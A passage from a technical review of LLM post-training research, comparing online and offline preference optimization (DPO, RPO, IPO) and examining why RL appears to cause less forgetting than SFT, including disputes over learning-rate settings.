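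$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

A step of gradient descent moves the weights along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The winner gets a positive weight and the loser an equal negative one, and both weights shrink once the model separates the pair by a wide margin. In the earlier three-response example, each comparison raises the winner's logit, lowers the loser's by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged. The stored pairs provide no direct signal about a response they never include, even if the model generates it 60% of the time.

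Online DPO keeps this loss but replaces the stored pairs with newly generated ones. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the basic version, in which the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, the DPO loss updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes such methods as keeping preference-based supervision while moving the samples closer to the current policy.

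That description omits a confound. The new responses have no preference labels, so a judge must supply them. If the judge is a person or a stronger model, its labels can add information that the stored data lack. A reward model fitted to the stored data adds no new information about human preferences, but it still provides additional labels. If online training performs better, the cause could therefore be the new labels, the new samples, or both.

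### A matched comparison

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline methods that started from the same preference labels. Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of human raters to relabel public datasets for four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabeled pairs. The online method first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label the policy's own responses. Both methods used IPO, which is related to DPO but pushes $\Delta$ toward a fixed target. Tang and colleagues scored the resulting policies with the golden model and compared them at equal KL distances from the starting model.

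Online training generally did better at a given distance from the starting model and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. Its lead was largest on summarization and helpfulness. Tuning cannot explain the lead, since the offline method was tested with many settings and the online method with only one. Both methods over-optimized, so quality eventually fell as training continued.

Better coverage may explain the advantage of online training, since a changing policy produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a fresh policy on the result. Replaying the data in its original order reproduces the online run, so the two runs differed only in order. The shuffled data improved little on ordinary offline training, except on the chatbot comparisons, where it came much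 closer to online performance. This experiment is also the best evidence on the confound from new labels, because both runs used the same responses and labels, so new labels cannot explain a gap between them. The remaining cause is timing, which could matter because each batch matches the policy that trains on it, or because the responses get better as the run proceeds.

Response quality did not explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues had a policy that had finished online training write both responses in each pair, and the golden model labeled them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved the starting model. The three-response example suggests why. If the dataset compares only the two correct responses and the judge has no preference between them, the training updates cancel on average, and the model still writes the wrong response 60% of the time. When Tang and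 colleagues varied which models wrote the stored pairs, drawing at least one of the two responses from the starting model helped most.

A policy can be used to classify a preference pair by picking the response whose probability has risen more, or fallen less, since the start of training. By this measure, offline policies classified 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies mostly stayed below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with the quality of the responses they wrote. Training also made the stored winners less likely, most of all offline. In the three-response example, a DPO step always raises the winner's probability. In a real network, however, responses share weights, and the loss depends only on the winner's change relative to the loser's, so training can reduce the loss by lowering both probabilities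 if the loser's falls further.

To test whether pushing down the losing responses was the cause, they switched to SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still led on two of three tasks, but training on the shuffled data now matched it. This suggests that timing matters mainly when the loss function also pushes responses down. Pushing down a losing response is much more useful when the policy currently produces that response.

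The gap between online training and training on shuffled data narrowed on two of three tasks with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. Since the main experiments used far smaller models than developers now deploy, this trend weakens the case that the exact timing of the data matters at current scales.

### Why online training should add nothing

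*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) objects that fresh samples labeled by a learned judge contain no new human preferences. All of the judge's information comes from the stored data and the starting model, and offline training has access to both.

They turn this objection into a theorem. For simplicity, set $\beta=1$ and replace the reference policy with an entropy bonus. Any policy $\pi$ then defines a reward, $r_\pi(y)=\log\pi(y)$, and offline training picks the policy whose reward best fits the preferences. RLHF picks the reward model $r$ that best fits them, then finds the policy proportional to $e^{r}$. If the available reward models are exactly the functions $r_\pi$, the best one is $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy offline training picks. The policy proportional to $e^{\log\hat\pi}$ is $\hat\pi$ itself, so RLHF and offline training produce the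 same policy. With a reference policy, a similar proof shows that RLHF and DPO agree, provided the policy class contains the optimum.

A related theorem shows that SPIN, which always treats a human demonstration as preferred over the model's own sample, has the same expected update as SFT when the loss is linear. The model's own samples all get the same weight, so their contributions to the update average to zero.

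In practice, online training still performed better. Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models to summarize posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same stored preferences ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The 1.4-billion-parameter model started with a win rate of 26.2%. Offline DPO raised this to 49.7%, a second pass over the stored data to 52.2%, and online DPO from the same starting model to 56.1%. All the runs used the same loss and hyperparameters, and all but the second pass used the same number of steps. But best-of-25 pairs also differ from stored pairs in how far apart the two responses are, which could make them more useful for reasons unrelated to whether the policy wrote them.

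Their explanation is that checking can be easier than generating. A reward model for summaries may need to learn only a few regularities, such as accuracy and brevity, while a policy must learn how to produce text that satisfies them. If neural networks learn simpler functions from less data, a reward model can learn more from the same preferences than a policy can. RL then finds a policy that does well under that simple reward model, so the whole procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The theorem fails in practice because the two kinds of model, though equally expressive, are not equally easy to learn. In support of this explanation, reward models much smaller than the policy picked its best summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy.

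The explanation predicts that the online advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* includes two tests of this. On two-word summaries, where generating takes almost no planning, offline DPO reached 21.9% and a further online round 23.2%. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the model never sees. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training gave no improvement there (0.352 against 0.354). The two-word result is more informative, because GPT-4o had written the stored pairs and replacing them with the policy's own samples still gained little. The ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation, which is that a judge cannot learn a standard that depends on text it has no access to.

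If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training helps mainly because of the learned judge, and sampling is just a way to apply it. Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data count against this view, because the data carried the judge's labels but training on them still worked less well than online training. The gap was smaller with larger policies or SFT on winning responses, so the evidence against the view is weaker there.

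Another experiment in the Pythia study helps separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the labels. The starting model wrote all the stored pairs, and GPT-4o labeled them. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, about what online DPO had achieved with the original data. Online DPO from the same starting model, which here amounts to relabeling that model's samples with the reward model, reached 58.8%. Using the starting model's own responses may therefore have closed most of the original gap. However, GPT-4o also judged the final test, which gives its labels an advantage over human ones. An additional online round, starting from the offline DPO policy, reached 65.2%, but that gain reflects both new samples and new labels.

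### When the true judge labels the new samples

The argument that sampling adds no information no longer holds when the true judge labels the fresh responses. Kim and colleagues analyze this case for a simplified class of policies. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of labels an offline learner needs to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the responses that matter to the target. Online DPO with large enough batches needs only about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels offline but only a fixed number of extra labels online. Each online round brings the policy closer to the target, which makes its next samples more informative about the remaining errors. The same paper also constructs a sampling scheme, designed before training, that converges in two rounds, so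 fast convergence doesn't require on-policy sampling.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO for protein structure prediction, giving both methods the same number of true labels and scoring structures from 0 to 1. With 100 labels, the methods barely differed. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every label count. The result comes from one protein, but it shows that online training can outperform offline training with the same number of labels, as long as those labels are true.

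Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, directly compared a learned judge with a true one, a 340-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia. The stored responses came from the starting model, so even the offline data began on-policy. The table gives win rates over that starting model on held-out prompts, so 50% means no improvement. RPO, their generalization of DPO, fits both the size and direction of the judge's score differences.

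| Training of Llama-3 | 8B win rate (%) | 70B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, labels from the true judge | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Offline RPO, scores from the true judge | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Online RPO, scores from the true judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Online RPO, scores from a learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |

With the true judge, moving from stored to fresh responses added about 8 points for both models. With a reward model learned from the stored preferences, online training barely beat the starting model and did far worse than offline DPO, which also used only the labels showing which response had won. The learned reward kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Fresh samples helped little because the reward model scored them inaccurately.

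This conflicts with the results of Tang and of Swamy, in which online training with learned judges beat offline training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did not investigate how best to train their reward model, so it may have been poor. A very large judge's preferences over open-ended chat may also be harder to learn than preferences over summaries, in which case the checking-versus-generating account would predict a smaller online advantage. A judge can also go out of date as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that online DPO with a weak model as judge may underperform unless the judge keeps up with the policy.

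Sun, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend online training when a strong judge is available. They recommend several rounds of offline training when human raters are the only source of labels, with the latest policy generating the responses to be labeled in each new round. In their experiments, the advantage of online training shrank as the number of offline rounds grew.

### When other models' responses work better

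Training on a model's own samples is not always better than training on existing responses, even when the same judge labels both. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the responses came either from the public UltraFeedback dataset or from the model itself, and the same small preference model labeled both. The table shows the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for response length.

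| Model and round | Stored responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first round | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after a round on stored responses | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Zephyr-7B, first round | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on stored responses | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2, first round | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Phi-2, after a round on stored responses | +0.47 | −1.05 |

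In the first round of training, Llama-3's own responses were three times as effective as the stored ones, while Zephyr's were 0.4 times as effective. After one round on stored data, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses than from the stored ones. Phi-2 gained almost nothing from stored data and got worse when trained on its own responses.

Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with two stages of alignment. In the early stage, a model rarely writes anything the judge would rate highly, so it learns little from comparisons between its own responses and benefits from diverse responses by others. In the later stage, it can write good responses, and data quality matters more than diversity.

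To check that these properties matter, and not just which model wrote the responses, they had Llama-3 write a third dataset for Zephyr, with responses that were better than the stored ones but less diverse. Training on this dataset first added 5.41 points, almost the same as training on Zephyr's own samples and less than half the gain from the stored data. After a round of training on stored data, it added 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 for more stored data and 12.51 for Zephyr's own samples. So off-policy data reproduced most of the pattern. Zephyr's own samples still led by about 4 points in the later stage, which could be due to on-policy sampling or to some other difference between the two datasets.

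The paper also proposes a rule for choosing the data. A judge compares the model's responses with the stored ones, and the model should train on whichever source wins more often. At the start, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and the rule picked the better source for all three. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of comparisons, but the model still gained more from stored data (8.52 points against 5.46). Because the rule is based on relative quality, not diversity, it can be used to identify when a model should switch sources but not to confirm that the early stage requires diversity.

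These results limit the general argument for fresh samples. As with Clay and colleagues' film quotation, a model's own sampling can miss good responses that stored responses from better models can supply.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Online and offline training are the ends of a range. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the training responses. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a fixed reward model scored the responses to chat prompts. The scores below are accuracy on MATH-500 and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o as judge. Scores in different columns come from different models.

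| Updates to the copy that writes responses | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | not reported | 58.5 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 62.8 |

Training on responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as fully online training on mathematics. On chat, a delay of 10 steps reduced performance only slightly, but a delay of 100 steps made training too unstable at the settings used. Fully online GRPO scored 58.1% and 59.1%, so the choice between two quite different loss functions mattered much less than the choice between offline and online training.

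Lanchantin and colleagues used the same source of reward throughout, which removed differences in label quality between the methods. The labels still added new information, because the checker and the reward model both scored responses that the offline run never contained. The results therefore resemble Kim and colleagues' case of an outside judge more than Swamy and colleagues' case of a fixed set of preferences. They also fit Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, in which performance dropped only when the order of the data was shuffled more than slightly.

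Online training had side effects in these runs. On mathematics, the model's next-token choices became much less varied in every run except the offline one. The offline run may have had the same drop, but the measurement used responses from the old policy and so could have missed it. On chat, responses grew longer because the reward model favored length. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which checkpoint to evaluate.

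Changing the loss may provide some of the benefit of fresh sampling. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that on-policy samples and clipping both help because they bring training closer to how people perceive the probability of a model's outputs. They built this perceptual distortion of probability into DPO, GRPO and a related objective. The modified versions could match their online counterparts even when trained on offline, off-policy data, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and ran up to six times faster. Standard offline DPO may therefore perform worse than online training partly because it gives stored responses the wrong weights, which a developer could correct without generating new responses.

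## Forgetting of old skills after training on a new task

The preference experiments scored each model on the behaviour it had just learned. Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, which researchers call forgetting. In 2025 several groups reported that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT, and two of them concluded that on-policy sampling is the reason. By late 2026 that conclusion faced the serious objection that the SFT runs may simply have used poor settings.

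### RL and SFT at equal new-task accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. In a fourth experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. For the robot model, they measured forgetting on opening and closing drawers. The RL runs used a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT runs used correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o as training data.

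At the best trade-offs each method reached, RL raised accuracy on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small SFT gains came with a sharp drop in old skills. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so model size made little difference.

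To find out which feature of RL reduces forgetting, the researchers trained models on the chemistry task with four methods. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce are on-policy, so they learn from the model's own responses, while SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO, are offline and learn from other models' responses. Only GRPO and SimPO also make wrong responses less likely. Models trained with the offline methods forgot much more than those trained on-policy, which forgot little, and they moved farther from the starting model in KL divergence to reach the same accuracy.

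The similarity between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce was nearly certain in advance, because the two follow the same update on average. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, and the GRPO variant in these experiments omits the usual division by the standard deviation. The comparison between SFT and 1–0 Reinforce is more informative, because both weight correct answers equally and ignore wrong ones. They differ in where the answers come from and in whether new answers are sampled as the policy changes. The ablation does not separate the effects of these two differences.

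### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any method. This takes far more training runs than are practical with a language model, so they used a three-layer network instead. For each picture of a handwritten digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it only on the digits and measured how much its clothing accuracy fell. Many policies are equally correct on the digit task, so SFT datasets could teach different ones. One dataset labeled every even number 0 and every odd number 1, while another used 0 or 4 for even numbers and 1 or 5 for odd numbers.

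Across roughly 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the KL divergence between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the trained policy $\pi$ on the new task's prompts. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, or 0.93 with the two policies swapped. Changes in weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, the fit to KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

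In the digit task, SFT and RL runs lay on the same curve, so the source of the samples made no visible difference to forgetting once two policies had moved equally far from their starting points. This suggests that on-policy sampling protects old skills by keeping the policy close to where it started.

If so, SFT should forget less than RL when its labels come from the nearest correct distribution. One can calculate that distribution exactly for the digit task, and SFT on labels drawn from it did forget less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. These results count against the idea that RL's update rule itself protects old skills. The nearest correct distribution is the starting network's own answers filtered for correctness, so the SFT that forgot less than RL was an idealized form of Self-SFT.

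The theorem that RL converges to the nearest correct policy supports these results only loosely. It assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. It also requires every policy in the family to give every response some probability, and at least one policy to be perfectly correct. Strictly, these conditions conflict whenever a wrong response exists, so perfect correctness can only be a limit. Each refit to the filtered samples must also be exact, or the errors across refits must have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, and leave open why changing the policy on new prompts damages its answers to old ones.

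Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that SFT can make a simple classifier forget an old task when RL does not. Each question has two possible answers, each of which can be expressed by several tokens, such as "4" and "four". The teacher always answers correctly but uses some tokens more often than their synonyms. SFT and RL push the model's choice of answer in the same direction. If the model initially scores synonyms equally, RL keeps those scores equal because all synonyms earn the same reward, whereas SFT raises the scores of the synonyms the teacher uses more often. The classifier outputs its highest-scoring token, so after SFT it can output a strongly favored token even on a prompt where that token's meaning is wrong. SFT therefore causes errors on a task the model had mastered, while RL causes none.

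The proof assumes that the teacher prefers one answer to the other, that the new prompts are off-center in the model's representation, and that updates are exact averages without sampling noise. Under these assumptions, it shows how imitating a harmless habit can damage an unrelated skill. The demonstrator in the earlier three-response example had such a habit, always choosing the same one of two correct responses.

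### Why concentrating on part of a target can protect the rest

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) starts from why one might expect a model to forget more with RL than with SFT: RL's reverse KL lets the model abandon parts of its target, while SFT's forward KL does not.

One study simulated forgetting with bell curves on a line. The target distribution had two humps, one for old knowledge with 75% of the probability and one for the new task with 25%. SFT trained on samples from the new hump only, while RL trained on samples from the policy. The study measured the policy's overlap with each hump on a scale from 0 to 1, and training continued until overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old hump to reach the new one. Overlap with the old hump fell by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL, as the usual reasoning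 predicts.

The order reversed when the policy itself had two modes, one near the old knowledge and one partway to the new task. RL moved the second mode to the new task and left the first largely intact. SFT stretched the second mode and then shifted probability away from the first, which reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. Covering the training data did not protect the old knowledge because the data contained none of it.

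RL's advantage in this model depends on already having a hump near the new task. When the new task lay farther away, RL caused forgetting too. The SFT runs used only two learning rates (the size of each training step). The higher one caused the forgetting and the lower one failed to reach the new hump, so a rate in between might have worked better than either.

### Testing the other ingredients of RL

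In their language-model experiments, Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) or Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). They tested each model on all three tasks, competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell below gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points.

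| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
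| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Because REINFORCE uses no advantage and still forgets little, they concluded that the advantage mainly affects how much a model learns. Part of the agreement between REINFORCE and GRPO again follows from the algebra, since their expected updates differ only in GRPO's rescaling. REINFORCE also learned little on some tasks, so it had less opportunity to forget. The MMLU column gives the fairest comparison with SFT, because REINFORCE gained nearly as much as SFT there.

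Removing the KL penalty from GRPO is a more independent test, since the penalty does change the expected update. Removing it made little difference to learning or forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. An explicit penalty is therefore not usually what preserves old skills.

### Fixed and refreshed samples

Self-SFT protects old skills less well than RL, even though the model writes its own training text in both, so who wrote the text cannot be all that matters. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. Self-SFT did better than SFT on the larger model's answers on IFEval, where the losses were 6.9, 26.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

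In the digit experiment, SFT on the starting network's own correct answers was the best method. The likely difference from the experiment with written answers is the number of possible responses. A digit label has ten values, so a modest dataset represents the starting distribution well. For written answers, Chen, Razin and colleagues drew only five responses per prompt, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest for two epochs (passes through the data).

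As with unfiltered samples, a fixed dataset this small teaches the model to imitate the particular wordings it contains, and the second epoch repeats the same updates. With new samples, the updates toward particular wordings cancel on average, while the updates toward correctness add up because every sample that passes the filter is correct. The measured distances are consistent with this explanation. On MMLU, Self-SFT moved Llama-3.2-1B almost as far from its starting policy as SFT did (a KL of 39.3 against 48.4), while GRPO moved it only 4.1.

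Chen, Razin and colleagues then tried Iterative-SFT, which generates a new set of correct answers at the start of each epoch. They trained two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU until the models matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy. The models forgot little or no more than they did with GRPO, so refreshing the data once per epoch was enough to keep forgetting close to GRPO's level. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that slightly stale samples still worked well in preference training.

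The data may not need to be even that fresh. A model trained with SFT on a fixed dataset of responses saved from a GRPO run gained slightly less than under GRPO and forgot only slightly more. Most of those responses came from later versions of the policy, so they were off-policy for the starting model. This agrees with the digit experiment, where SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs also matched RL. A dataset can apparently preserve old skills without on-policy sampling if training on it leads to a policy near the starting one.

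### Competing explanations

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to its advantage term. They trained a vision-language model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each set had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. They argue that GRPO makes no update when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps training the model toward the reference answer, even on questions far beyond its ability. They call this explanation empirically motivated and not formally proven.

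GRPO may forget little because it makes no update when every response to a prompt is wrong, and so skips the hardest prompts. Shenfeld's and Chen's groups both reject this explanation because methods without an advantage also forget little. That rebuttal is incomplete, because plain REINFORCE with a 0-or-1 reward skips those prompts too. Self-SFT is a better counterexample. It also drops those prompts, since it keeps only correct answers, but it still forgets heavily. Skipping hard prompts might help, but it is not sufficient to prevent forgetting.

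Lai and colleagues' comparison also has problems. Their SFT runs used a learning rate ten times that of the RL runs, and the two methods did not learn equally. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised the score from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it to 41.3%. Some of SFT's extra forgetting could be a result of learning more.

The KL law also has exceptions. When Chen, Razin and colleagues measured the same distance in their two smallest models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. The correlation is weak partly because it pools different tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama-3.2-1B by 70.6 and caused no forgetting, while SFT on IFEval moved it by 61.1 and caused a loss of 26.2 points. Within a task, GRPO always had both the smallest distance and the smallest loss. But between SFT and Self-SFT, the model that moved farther forgot less in four of six comparisons. In these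 data, KL separates RL from the two SFT methods but poorly predicts which SFT method causes more forgetting.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) reports a sharper exception. Three versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model drifted almost equally far from the original (0.0109 to 0.0110 on Nie's scale), but they kept 83% of their scores on two unrelated benchmarks after aggressive SFT, 95% after on-policy distillation and 99% after RL. Nie's explanation is that updates do less harm when they apply to partial answers the model would write itself. However, the drift scale compares word-level features of the outputs, not probabilities, so two models with equal drift could still differ greatly in KL. The aggressive SFT run also lowered accuracy on its target task, while a milder SFT run raised it without forgetting.

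In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (January 2026), Diao, Yang and colleagues traced the forgetting to particular tokens. These tokens are "confident conflicts", where the model is almost sure of the next token but the training text contains a different one. The model's prediction then has low entropy and gives the training token a low probability. Such tokens are common in text from other authors but not in the model's own samples, because a model rarely samples a very unlikely token when another one dominates.

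Training tokens that contradict a confident prediction might contribute to forgetting because of how SFT pushes the logits. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01. If a single rival has 0.98, the push is +0.99 on the training token's logit and −0.98 on the rival's. If 99 rivals have 0.01 each, the push on the training token is the same, but the push on each rival is only −0.01. The total push, measured as the length of the vector, is about 40% larger in the first case, and it weakens a confident prediction that was well founded in most contexts.

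Diao and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting by ignoring the loss on tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, but this also hindered learning of the new task. A gentler version, which weights each token's loss by the model's entropy at that point, kept most of the benefit. For Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics, it reduced the average drop in general benchmark scores from 4.6 points to 1.0, with almost the same mathematics score. For GLM4-9B, it reduced the drop only from 6.0 points to 3.9.

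Off-policy data, which comes from another model, need not cause much forgetting once the tokens with confident conflicts lose their influence. But these conflicts do not explain all forgetting. Self-SFT data should contain few of them, at least when training starts, yet Llama-3.2-1B lost more than 33 points after Self-SFT on MMLU.

### Did the SFT runs use poor settings?

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested whether a lower learning rate would let SFT learn the target task with less forgetting. They reran Self-SFT at a tenth of the default rate. The model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten epochs instead of two. They concluded that SFT involves a trade-off between learning and forgetting.

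Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had reached a more favorable view of low rates. They trained models on medical calculations and on matching products to shopping queries. A rate of $10^{-6}$ usually gave about the same accuracy on those tasks as rates several times higher, with much less damage to mathematics, coding and instruction following. They also derived an upper bound on forgetting,

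$$\text{forgetting}\;\le\;k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $\Delta$ is the required improvement on the new task, $\lambda$ is the size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the bound allows some forgetting at any rate. Their experiments likewise showed that low rates do not always suffice. They compared SFT only with other SFT runs, so their results show that earlier studies may have exaggerated its harm, without showing that it can equal RL.

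Other SFT experiments with lower learning rates have had mixed results. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), cutting the rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ raised the final IFEval score from 54.4% to 68.9% and lowered the scores on two competition mathematics tests by less than one point each. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3-14B-Base. After one epoch on reasoning data, IFEval had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. The low-rate model had also learned less mathematics, and its IFEval score barely recovered after a second epoch. A lower learning rate therefore does not always reduce forgetting, especially for a base model early in training.

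In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach tested SFT directly against RL in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They reran four of Chen, Razin and colleagues' settings, changing only the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step) for SFT. The cells again give the change on the trained task and the average change on the others.

| Model and trained task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
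|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The first row is the case where SFT had looked worst. With better settings, SFT learned as much as GRPO and forgot nothing, even though all its training text still came from another model. GRPO still did better in two other rows. On IFEval with the larger model, it learned more than SFT and retained about as much. On MMLU with the smaller model, it learned more and forgot less. In the last row, SFT learned more than GRPO but also forgot more.

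Joshi and colleagues' 8B runs with the original settings used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, taken from the released training script. The appendix to *Retaining by Doing* lists a rate ten times lower. The rerun reproduced the severe forgetting at the script's rate, so the published forgetting may reflect a much higher learning rate than the paper describes.

Batch size may explain why Chen, Razin and colleagues' own test of a low learning rate failed. They used batches of 64 or 128 examples. Joshi and colleagues used batches of 16 in three of the four settings, which gives eight times as many steps per epoch as a batch of 128. With enough steps, a model can learn a task even at a low learning rate. The two tests also used different data, since Chen, Razin and colleagues trained on the model's own answers and Joshi and colleagues trained on the larger model's.

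This objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which swept SFT learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ and batch sizes from 16 to 128. Yet when Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same chemistry questions, with settings inside that range, it gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost an average of only 1.4 elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported substantial forgetting at high chemistry accuracy for a model of that size. Different demonstrations or benchmarks could explain the conflict. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the SFT forgetting reported in a later paper from Shenfeld's group, and do not know why.

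Part of the loss may be a change in how a model answers rather than in what it knows. At the highest learning rate in Joshi and colleagues' sweeps, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. In an extreme case reported by Chen, Razin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark dropped from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, compared with 42.0% after GRPO. The released Countdown demonstrations contain no reasoning, so the model may have learned to answer everything briefly. Knowledge that survives training is easier to recover than knowledge that training has erased, though a user would notice the damage either way.

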